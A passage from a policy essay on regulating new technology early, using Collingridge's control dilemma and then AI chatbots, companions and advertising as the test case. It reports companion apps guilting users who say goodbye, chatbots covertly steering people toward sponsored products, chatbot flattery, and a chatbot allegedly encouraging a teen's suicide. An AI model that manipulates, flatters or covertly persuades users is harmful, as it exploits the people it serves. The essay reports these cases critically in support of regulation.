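Collingridge expected people to make mistakes like the 180-day line in American email law. He did not think better forecasts would help much, since people deciding about a new technology often cannot even list the possible outcomes. His answer to the control dilemma was to make corrigible decisions, whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply.

### Collingridge's answer

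Suppose a country expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new electricity. It can build one large power station for £1 billion or twenty small ones for £60 million each. The large station is £200 million cheaper if the forecast is right. But if the country needs only half as much, it can stop after ten small stations and spend £600 million, while the large one would still cost £1 billion. The small stations cost less on average if the chance of needing only half is above one in three.

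Collingridge generally favoured the small stations. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised decision-makers to keep several options open, prefer low fixed costs when they do not know what a correction would cost, discover mistakes sooner, and limit entrenchment. His cases included high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All were hard to correct because they took years to build, came in large units and needed a lot of money and specialised infrastructure.

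Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that deciding how much flexibility is worth having requires some kind of forecast. The choice between power stations, for example, depends on the chance of low demand. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars or the damage the pollution would do. Some mistakes are also too small to justify expensive precautions, and a flexible approach may be too slow for an urgent problem such as finding a cure for AIDS.

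Croy still thinks some of the options developers pursue should be corrigible, and points out that ignorance comes in degrees. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908, because by then they had decades of experience with cars. Regulators of digital products are often in a similar position, since even a new app may rely on online advertising, which is more than thirty years old.

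Collingridge is less helpful on who should decide that something is a mistake. A firm may consider its advertising system a success while its users consider it a mistake. Collingridge wanted the groups concerned to share power, each with a veto, but Genus and Stirling note that he did not explain how to identify everyone a technology affects, or how weak groups could gain real influence. He worried about official secrecy and fields that a single scientist dominates, as well as the paid experts who defend established technologies. For example, Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

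### Five kinds of revisable rule

Collingridge wrote mainly about technologies, but legislators can use his advice by making rules easy to revise or by writing rules that keep products easy to change.

| Kind of rule | What it keeps open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Whether the rule continues | A useful rule lapses, or legislators renew a bad one without reviewing it |
| Trial | Whether to allow a practice, or adopt a rule, more widely | Nobody has the power to act on the results |
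| Disclosure and data access | The product's design and monetisation model | The firm obstructs researchers, or nobody acts on what they find |
| Data portability | Users' choice of product | Users stay because their friends do |
| Limit on a payment incentive | The product's features | The firm finds another payment that rewards the same behaviour |

### Expiry dates

A law with an expiry date lapses if legislators do nothing. To keep it, its supporters have to win another vote, whereas they could keep an ordinary law by blocking every attempt at repeal.

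Congress put an expiry date on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that let the FBI demand business records in terrorism investigations, and renewed the section several times. Then in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a replacement that ended this bulk collection. The deadline gave the programme's critics much more bargaining power, but earlier deadlines had produced no comparable reform while the programme was secret. The revised section lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal.

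A temporary favour to an industry can also become permanent, even if it has an expiry date. In 1998 Congress barred states from introducing taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the subject. The commission did not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make a formal recommendation. Congress changed some details of the ban but kept extending it, and made it permanent in 2016, when the internet was no longer a young industry.

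American states have tried expiry dates on a larger scale. Colorado passed a general "sunset law" in 1976, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them, and 35 other states had similar laws by 1981. Several states later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took so much time. An expiry date can force legislators to vote on a rule, but they may not study it first.

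When considering an expiry date, legislators have to weigh the risk that a good rule will lapse against the risk that a bad one will survive. In the worked example on option value, a restriction was worth 3.5 if regulators were certain to learn the truth but had only an even chance of lifting a mistaken rule. With an expiry date, a mistaken rule lapses automatically, which raises the value to 7. But if legislators fail to renew a necessary rule, the harmful practice returns and causes a loss of 30. The practice is harmful in 30 per cent of cases, so if *p* is the chance of this failure, the restriction is worth 7 − 9*p*. The expiry date is an improvement as long as *p* is below about 39 per cent.

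### Trials that lead nowhere

Stockholm's trial of congestion charges led to a referendum. Trials often lack such a clear next step.

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a trial of a new way to regulate medical software, in which it would assess the companies that made the software and rely less on reviewing each product before sale. That August, three law professors pointed out that Congress had not given the FDA any new authority to adopt such a system, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Professors Offer 3 Questions on FDA's New Digital Health Framework*. The trial was reasonable as research, but it could not change the law. The FDA's final report in 2022 found that a new system would be useful but that the agency could not create it alone, according to Olsen in *Q&A*.

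The FDA is now running a narrower trial. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* describes how patients in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, can use certain digital devices under supervision while the makers collect data on the results. In *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), Morgan Lewis doubts that the trial will change much in how the FDA regulates. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, Cortez (2019) argues that the agency's experiments need evaluation. Otherwise, the agency could not tell whether a new approach worked better than the old one.

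A trial can also start too late to be useful. By the time aviation regulators let Amazon test a delivery drone outdoors in 2015, the company had moved on to newer designs and was testing them abroad, according to Democracy's *Fewer, Faster, Smarter*.

### Data, portability and payment

Data-access rules help outsiders find mistakes sooner. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Platforms could withdraw the access they had offered voluntarily, as Meta did in August 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track how posts spread. A legal duty is harder to abandon, though firms may still resist it. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The duty applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users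 in the EU. An early rule would need a much lower threshold, because a service that large may already be hard to change.

Data portability makes it easier to switch services. The GDPR, for instance, gives people a right to move the data they have provided to one service to another. Requiring a common format is probably easiest when a product is new, before each firm has built its systems around its own format. Because portability does not move a user's friends, the EU's Digital Markets Act also requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that ask for it. The duty took effect in March 2024, but the first two rivals, BirdyChat and Haiket, were not ready to connect until November 2025. Both were tiny, so the rule came too late to preserve strong competitors, though it may help new ones.

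Regulators can also limit how a firm earns money without restricting its product's features. At the end of 2012, Britain banned financial advisers from taking commission on new investments from the companies whose products they recommended. Advisers could still recommend any product, but they had to charge the client a fee. The ban removed an obvious reason to give bad advice. It also made advice less attractive to people with small savings, who were reluctant to pay a fee high enough for advisers to think it worth their time.

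The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using children's personal data to target advertisements at them. This gives platforms less reason to build profiles of children, but a platform paid for each advertisement it shows has as much reason as before to keep children watching. To reduce compulsive use, a regulator would have to restrict a different incentive, such as payment for each view.

A public body that pays for a product can choose what to reward. As Morgan Lewis explains, Medicare's new ACCESS programme makes regular payments to organisations that use technology to manage conditions such as diabetes and depression, but pays the full amount only if patients reach measurable goals. This gives the organisations a reason to improve patients' health, though they may also seek out patients likely to improve anyway.

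### Warnings or binding rules

American agencies usually make a binding rule by publishing a proposal, collecting comments and defending the result in court, which can take years. In *Agency Threats*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2011) defends a faster method, in which an agency uses a speech, a letter or a private meeting to warn firms that it may act if they don't change their behaviour. Wu thinks such threats suit fast-changing industries, because a formal rule based on poor information may last for many years, while doing nothing allows business models to settle "without any public input". He finds threats much harder to justify in settled industries.

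Wu's main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. Powell told internet providers to let customers use the applications they wanted. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small phone company accused of blocking internet calls. In less than a month the company promised to stop and paid $15,000, although the FCC had no specific rule against blocking.

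Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that agencies can instead hold an inquiry, or start writing a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. If a regulator knows too little to write a good rule, its threats are likely to be mistaken too, and firms cannot safely ignore them. Brito also corrects Wu's other example, letters warning shops that clothes they sold as bamboo might be rayon. Wu wrote that the letters led to action against manufacturers, but the FTC had taken action against four manufacturers in August 2009, before it wrote to 78 retailers the following January.

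Brito uses the example of Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets, to show the harm that threats can do. The toy's maker closed after pressure from product safety regulators. The example is less one-sided than he suggests, because children had swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), Cortez objects to Wu on different grounds, arguing that an agency that starts with threats may never write a proper rule. The FDA published a draft policy on medical software in 1987 and revised it in 1989, but never completed it. The agency withdrew the draft in 2005, after software had changed enormously. Cortez argues that weak early policies can persist until a tragedy or major failure revives interest in regulation.

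The FDA's later record supports this argument. It issued guidance in 2005 on what software makers should submit for review, and did not publish a new draft until 2021. A lawyer quoted by Epstein Becker Green said it was mostly as if the industry had been "operating without guidance" for several years, because the agency had stopped following the old document. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced the 2005 guidance.

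Cortez contrasts the FDA with the FCC, which followed Powell's warning with binding rules in 2010. Later events make this example less encouraging. A court struck down most of those rules in 2014. The FCC adopted stronger ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck them down in January 2025. The FCC acted firmly, but Congress had never clearly given it authority to impose such rules.

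Wu's approach also has a political weakness, because it relies on agencies to represent the public fairly. Walters (2026) finds that the last two presidential administrations aggressively used agencies' public communications to pursue goals that might exceed the agencies' legal powers. Few laws restrict these communications, so officials can use them for partisan purposes and pressure firms without having to justify it in court.

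Cortez thinks binding rules can be temporary. He suggests that agencies experiment with the timing and enforcement of rules. If they do use threats, he suggests treating them as a short step towards a binding rule. A binding rule with an expiry date would address much of Wu's concern about lasting mistakes, provided the agency has the authority to adopt it and can do so quickly enough.

*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) advises regulators to be neutral by default between established firms and innovators. For example, a rule against using private messages for advertising should apply to a large, established messaging service as well as a new one.

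### Responsible innovation

Wu and Cortez discuss what regulators should do once a firm has brought a new product or practice to market. Responsible innovation, which the EU adopted as a theme of its research funding in the 2010s, tries to influence the choice of technology before then. It has four aims. A firm planning a messaging app would explore several ways people might use it (anticipation) and invite users and other people the app might affect to discuss the plans (inclusion). The firm would also examine its own motives and assumptions (reflexivity) and change the app in response to what it learned (responsiveness).

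Genus and Stirling argue that in practice this often leaves the most important choice to those already in charge. European programmes typically start with a technology that powerful institutions favour and look for social problems it might solve. They less often start with a problem and compare ways to solve it. Public discussions may also take place on the organisers' terms while officials and firms make the main decisions elsewhere. For example, the messaging firm might ask people which advertisements they find acceptable without letting them consider a subscription instead. Genus and Stirling want more open disagreement and more accountability to people outside the usual circle of scientists, funders and firms.

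But giving more people a say can slow useful change. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible too, and Genus and Stirling accept that small, reversible steps may be too slow for problems such as climate change. The vetoes Collingridge wanted could protect people from a harmful product, but they would also have let taxi owners keep Uber out of a city whose passengers wanted it.

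## AI chatbots and companions as the present test

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Character.AI and Replika offer chatbots mainly for this purpose, but many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Some critics think governments acted too late on social media and want governments to regulate these products now.

### Two arguments for acting now

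Bernstein's *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* (2025) extends her earlier argument about internet privacy to children's use of AI companions. She thinks governments could have prevented much of the harm from social media by pushing companies away from making money from users' attention before those companies had large businesses to defend. She writes that companion companies' business models are "still in flux" and that children are less invested in companions than in social media or games. She concedes that an early rule may restrict benefits nobody knows about yet, but she thinks societies usually make the opposite mistake of celebrating innovation until it is too late to act.

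Bernstein's proposals come from American state laws on social media. A state could require companies to take reasonable care not to harm children, or to identify and reduce risks such as conversations about suicide. It could restrict features that keep children talking, including notifications, excessive praise and promises of lasting friendship. It could set a minimum age, perhaps temporarily, or give parents more control. Bernstein values lawsuits because they force companies to reveal how they designed their products, but she thinks regulation can work faster.

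Her essay also says that companions already run on an "engagement-based business model" like that of social media, which sounds more settled than a model in flux. Both descriptions can be true if a company has decided to keep people talking as long as possible but not who will pay. In that case, it may still be early for a rule on advertising but already somewhat late for one on addictive design.

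*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, focuses on advertising. A company that depends on advertising to fund its chatbot has an incentive to design it to make users emotionally attached so that they stay, agree with them so that they keep talking, and draw out intimate details that help target advertisements. Goutbeek wants the European Union to address these incentives before they become entrenched. The paper proposes restricting advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, imposing a duty of care on their makers, and rating companions for safety much as European crash tests rate cars.

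The advertising proposal would be hard to put into law because, as Goutbeek recognises, many people start using a chatbot for work and only gradually begin to confide in it. The same product may help someone with both a spreadsheet and a divorce. A restriction on "emotional" products would miss ChatGPT if it were based on the maker's intentions. Basing it on how some people use ChatGPT might extend it to everything the product does. Legislators could instead apply the rule to each conversation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, already says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, so it must have some way to recognise them.

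### How chatbots earn their money

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort. But on 9 February 2026 the company began testing advertisements on American adults who used the free version of ChatGPT or its cheapest subscription. OpenAI labels the advertisements and places them below the answers. It promised that they would not influence the answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations.

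OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. In the about two months to late October, the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, and the ads reached 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the annual rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). The $3 billion rate may not last through January. Some advertising agencies had complained in August that the ads were not working for them, as MediaPost's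 *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported.

Advertising is still a small part of what OpenAI earns. Its total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). 孙 (2026) reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that Friar said consumers and businesses each supplied about half of third-quarter revenue. If that split still held in November, the company's income looked roughly like this.

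| Source of income | Yearly rate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and developers | $25 billion | 50% |
| Consumer subscriptions | $22–23 billion | 44–46% |
| Advertising | $2–3 billion | 4–6% |

Nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, and each brings in an average of somewhat more than $220 a year. At that rate, OpenAI could replace all its advertising income with about 14 million new subscribers, and it gained about 22 million in the third quarter. It would probably need more than 14 million, since new subscribers may choose cheaper plans, but it could survive a rule against advertising today. Meta, by contrast, earned 99 per cent of its $164.5 billion revenue from advertising in 2024, according to Goutbeek.

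OpenAI's main source of income has also changed quickly. Consumers supplied about 60 per cent of the company's income at the start of 2026, but by August businesses supplied more than half (IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026)). Friar had not expected the two shares to be equal until the end of the year.

Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot, now called Copilot, since 2023. Google puts them in the AI-written answers on its search pages, but in January 2026 the head of its AI laboratory said it had no plans to put them in its Gemini chatbot. A chatbot can also support an advertising business without showing advertisements itself. Since December 2025 Meta has used what people tell its AI to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU, Britain or South Korea.

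In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, and mocked chatbot ads in Super Bowl commercials. The promise is voluntary, and Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it changed its mind. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although the companies count some sales differently. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and developers, so its success is weak evidence that a free chatbot for a billion people can do without advertisers. Perplexity, an AI search company, has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It began showing ads in 2024 and was abandoning them by early 2026 because it feared they would make people distrust its answers.

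### A billion users and an unsettled business

Regulation of ChatGPT would not necessarily come late just because more than 1.2 billion people use it each week. The product is hard to call new, but a product's monetisation model and typical uses can settle at different times.

The monetisation model is still changing, but the first premise, that such models become hard to change, is a reason to expect it to settle. Advertisers are building campaigns and hiring staff for ChatGPT, and OpenAI is under pressure to please them. Its adjusted operating loss rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, as Dina reports, and the company has postponed selling shares to the public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue did not grow in October or November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026)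 reports that the company now wants employees to concentrate on raising revenue soon instead of attracting more users.

How people use chatbots is partly settled. OpenAI and a group of economists studied more than a million ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that nearly four-fifths were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only about 2 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and a similar share concerned products to buy. But the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 to 73 per cent in a year, so typical uses were still changing.

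Surveys of teenagers suggest much more use of AI for companionship. Bernstein cites one in which 72 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one regularly. Goutbeek cites another in which 42 per cent of high school students said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend, and 19 per cent said that they or a friend had used it as a romantic partner. The second survey's figures can count the same student many times, because every friend who knows about the student's use can also say yes.

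These numbers make one part of Bernstein's case harder to defend. She expects a minimum age for companions to meet weaker opposition than one for social media because companions are not yet a normal part of growing up. That may be true of romantic chatbots, but if half of teenagers already use companions regularly, companions are well on the way to becoming normal. A ban on paid influence over chatbots' answers does not have this problem, since hardly anyone is used to the practice yet.

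### Attachment, memory and switching

Chatbots lack the network effect that keeps people on social media, since a ChatGPT user can move to Claude without bringing any friends. Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment can keep users from leaving instead. When OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. Replika removed erotic role play in 2023 and also reversed course after users reacted as though they had lost a partner.

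Both cases show that some people become strongly attached, but they are poor evidence against advertising in particular. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, and Replika earned its money mainly from subscriptions. Companies that charge by the month also have a reason to encourage attachment, because attached users are less likely to cancel, and banning advertisements would not change that. Users' attachment did not stop OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

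Stored memory is a more ordinary reason not to switch assistants. An assistant with a record of someone's job, allergies and children's names gives more useful answers than one without it. In March 2026 Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for importing this information from a rival assistant. The user copies a request into the old assistant, which lists the information it has stored, and then pastes that list into the new one. Companies did not need to agree on a common standard first, because a language model can read notes in any format. The method works less well for companions, because a list of facts does not reproduce a familiar voice or shared jokes.

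People can leave a chatbot quickly when they want to. In late February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military, about four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on one Saturday as on the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. But by the autumn, ChatGPT had many more users than before the protest. The people who deleted it were probably not those who relied on it most, and some may have kept using it in a browser.

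The second premise is weaker for general assistants than it was for social networks. It may hold for companions, which are designed to foster attachment. An experiment like the one that paid people to try Bing could test this by offering people with long and short chat histories the same amount to try a different chatbot.

### Sponsored answers

A search engine sells space next to its results, but a chatbot could work a paid recommendation into its answer, where it would be harder to recognise as advertising. Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this on 179 people with a chatbot that mentioned products in its replies. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and preferred the replies that contained hidden ones. When the chatbot disclosed its advertising, people tried to change the advertising settings by asking the chatbot, and did not click on the notice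 to learn more.

In two experiments in 2026, Francesco Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 participants to pick an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. The search page gave sponsored books better positions, but only 22 per cent of the people who used it chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61 per cent did. Most did not notice that it was steering them, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

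The participants had little at stake, since whichever book they chose was free, and they might resist more if they were choosing a mortgage. The experiments also tested promotion within a chatbot's answers, which OpenAI says it does not do. ChatGPT's advertisements appear outside its answers, much like ordinary search advertisements, which seemed to help users in the large experiment that Sahni and Zhang analysed.

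But the results give some support to the fourth premise, that regulators can know enough to choose a useful rule. They show what a chatbot could do for advertisers, and no large company yet admits to earning money that way. A law against paid influence on answers would therefore cost OpenAI nothing unless it broke its promise. Goutbeek adds that in experiments, AI conversations have moved voters' preferences by two or three percentage points, about four times the effect of traditional advertising, although researchers have found little effect on real elections so far.

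### Trials on emotional dependence

The evidence on companionship is more mixed. Goutbeek describes month-long randomised trials with 3,532 participants, in which people grew more attached to an AI that behaved as though it wanted a relationship with them. Participants assigned to use AI more frequently reported no measurable improvement in well-being, but they wanted to use it more. One would expect this pattern from a harmful habit, though a month may be too short for either benefits or serious harms to appear.

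In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether it wrote or spoke, how expressive its voice was, and whether people discussed personal subjects. People who used it most ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. However, participants chose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Speaking to the chatbot seemed better than typing for people who used it a little, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

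Other trials found benefits. Among 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, those who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, improved more over four weeks than those on a waiting list. That is a weak comparison, although many people would otherwise be on a waiting list. Goutbeek also cites research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues in which a single 15-minute conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness.

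De Freitas and colleagues have also examined how companion apps respond when people try to leave. Five of the six popular apps they studied sometimes replied to a goodbye with guilt, a plea or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The sixth, designed for mental health, never did. Across all six, roughly two in five goodbyes received such a reply. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye when the app used these tactics, mostly because they were curious or annoyed.

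A regulator can object to an AI companion that begs a 14-year-old not to go to bed, even if the long-term effects of companions are still unknown. The tactic is visible in the transcript, and an app can work without it. Questions about loneliness, social skills or the effects of growing up with an artificial friend will take years to answer, and European law may delay the answers further. Goutbeek warns that studying a chatbot's effects in a clinical setting may legally make it a medical device, which must meet much stricter requirements.

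In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. At least seven other lawsuits related to suicide followed. Courts have not yet established how far chatbots caused these deaths. But few people dispute that a chatbot should respond safely to a child who talks about suicide, so regulators can write a rule on this without predicting how companies will make money.

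### Objections and replies

Critics of early rules say that a ban on chatbot advertising would hurt the poorest people. *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake*, from R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that somebody has to pay for expensive computers, and that if advertisers cannot, companies will charge more or give free users less. R Street thinks companies should try different business models and let customers choose. It dismisses Anthropic's commercials as easy for a company with few consumers to serve.

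More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users do not pay, and many live in countries where an American subscription is expensive, so R Street's point is a serious one. At present, though, advertising pays for little of their use. It brings in $3 billion a year, or about $750 million a quarter, at the current rate, which is roughly 7 per cent of OpenAI's latest quarterly loss. Investors and paying customers cover most of the rest. They will not do so for ever, so advertising may become much more important to free users.

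Letting people choose between business models also protects them only if they can tell how each model affects the product. Someone can see that ChatGPT has advertisements and Claude does not, and may reasonably accept advertisements in return for a free service. The experiments with hidden recommendations suggest that the same person could not detect paid influence on the answers. R Street's argument is therefore strongest against a ban on all advertising and has little force against a ban on secret persuasion. A ban on advertising based on what people have confided in a chatbot over months is an intermediate case. It would still allow an advertisement for running shoes under a question about running shoes.

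*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another American think tank, accuses legislators of reusing flawed social media rules. It says many bills define chatbots so broadly that they would cover a shop's customer service assistant, which users are unlikely to become emotionally attached to. It also warns that a duty to prevent "harm" is so vague that companies, to avoid lawsuits, might refuse to discuss mental health or sexuality with teenagers who have nobody else to ask. In its view, checking everyone's age would make adults reveal their identities, and banning children would leave some of them without support at night.

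ITIF supports some measures, including procedures for conversations about suicide, labels on sponsored answers, better parental controls and more research. It also accepts that daily login rewards can manipulate children, but it would rather let parents switch them off than ban them.

ITIF's objection to broad definitions is sound, and legislators have started to respond. A revised federal bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, sorts chatbots into categories and drops an earlier requirement for parents to register children's accounts. ITIF is less convincing on flattery. It cites a study in which people preferred chatbots that flattered them even when the advice was bad, and treats this as a reason not to regulate flattery. But if people like bad advice because it flatters them, their preference is poor evidence that the product serves them well, and competition for users will make the problem worse. ITIF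 also says that most people ignore warning labels, which weakens its proposal to rely on labels for sponsored answers. An advertising label is more specific than a general warning, but it did not help in the e-book experiments.

### How far the social media analogy goes

Bernstein and Goutbeek both rely on a comparison with social media. It holds in some respects and fails in others.

| | Social media | AI chatbots |
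|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Almost entirely advertisers | Mostly subscribers and businesses so far |
| Why leaving is hard | Friends stay behind | Attachment, habit and stored memory |
| What more use costs the company | Very little | Computing time for every answer |
| How advertising can influence people | Posts and videos in a feed | Potentially the answer itself |
| Who can see the harm | Other users and researchers can see many posts | Conversations are private |
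| Who produces the content | Mostly users | The company's own system |

Each answer costs money to produce, which weakens the analogy more than critics usually admit. ChatGPT's advertisements earn $3 billion a year, or less than one cent a day for each of its roughly 1.1 billion free users, so an extra hour of conversation could easily cost OpenAI more than it brings in. Subscribers who pay a fixed price are also cheaper to serve if they talk less. This may be one reason dedicated companions raise more concern about excessive use than general assistants do. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, nearly eight times as long as an average ChatGPT session, though this compares a whole day with a single session.

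The restraint is unlikely to last, because computing is getting cheaper. Once an answer costs almost nothing, companies that fund chatbots with advertising will have much the same reason as Facebook to keep people talking. Legislators who wait until then will face a larger advertising business than today's.

Chatbot use is more private than social media use. A parent may find out that a daughter is arguing with classmates online because the classmates' parents may notice it too. Bernstein doubts that parental controls are enough by themselves, because a child can talk to a companion without anyone else knowing. Researchers also have difficulty seeing these conversations, so regulators may learn more slowly from use than they did with social media. In the worked example on option value, a low chance of learning under a restriction was a reason to allow a practice. With chatbots, the chance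 of learning is low even if the practice is allowed, so waiting for evidence loses much of its benefit.

Late regulation may be easier for chatbots than for social networks because chatbot companies may have less legal immunity (last row of the table). Section 230 applies to what users write, and it is doubtful that it covers a chatbot's answers, which come from the company's own system. In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death go ahead. That November the company stopped children from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it settled with her and several other families. Character.AI was already established, yet it changed its product within months of coming under legal pressure. Few social networks have done that, though Character.AI was also much smaller than Meta.

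### Laws and proposals

By August 2026 American states were considering nearly 100 bills on chatbots, according to ITIF. Most laws and proposals target one of four things.

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Payment incentives | Utah forbids mental-health chatbots to use conversations to target advertisements. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising on chatbots, and the CHATBOT Act would ban targeted advertising. |
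| Design features | Vermont prohibits designs that predictably cause compulsive use by children. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits unpredictable rewards for continuing to use a chatbot. |
| Age | The GUARD Act would ban companions for everyone under 18. |
| Disclosure | California and New York require companions to tell users that they are not human. |

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. A company must tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, refer them to crisis services, and report each year how many such referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards,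 but legislators removed that part.

The law's yearly reports will provide useful information about how often people using companion chatbots are in crisis, but the law does not change companies' reasons for encouraging attachment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which he feared would amount to a ban on chatbots for children.

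Utah's HB 452, from 2025, most closely resembles the early rule on private messages that a legislator might write for a new messaging app. It applies only to mental-health chatbots and requires them to label any advertisements they show. Few of these chatbots depended on advertising when the law passed, so it had little to disrupt. The law does not cover general assistants, though far more people probably discuss their troubles with ChatGPT than with a specialised app.

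In January 2026, Markey wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot makers to ask how they planned to use advertising and how they would protect children and sensitive conversations. His bill, which followed in March, would forbid all advertising, a much wider restriction than Utah's. ITIF quotes the concern behind the bill that companies could weave advertisements "directly into responses", but banning only that practice would address the concern while still letting companies use advertising to pay for free access.

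Congress has been more active on children's safety. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes rules on chatbots. A Senate committee had unanimously backed the GUARD Act in April. Both bills show that age limits and safety procedures can attract Republicans and Democrats, but rules on how chatbots make money have had much less support.

Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from acting. In May 2025 the House voted to block most state laws on AI for ten years, but in July the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a national law to replace them. Supporters of a single law argue that a small company cannot follow fifty different ones. Under the order, the national law should leave states' protections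 for children in place, so rules like California's are less likely to be overridden than a state ban on advertising to adults would be. This gives states a reason to write chatbot laws about children even where the same problem affects everyone.

In Europe, the main opportunity is the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law against manipulative and addictive design. When Goutbeek wrote in April 2026, the European Commission was expected to propose it in the second half of the year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, and at that speed the new law would arrive in about 2030. By comparison, ChatGPT's advertising reached 89 countries in less than nine months. Until the new law arrives, European regulators will have to rely on existing consumer and digital laws. Goutbeek thinks these contain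 many of the right principles but will be hard to enforce because outsiders can't see users' conversations with chatbots.
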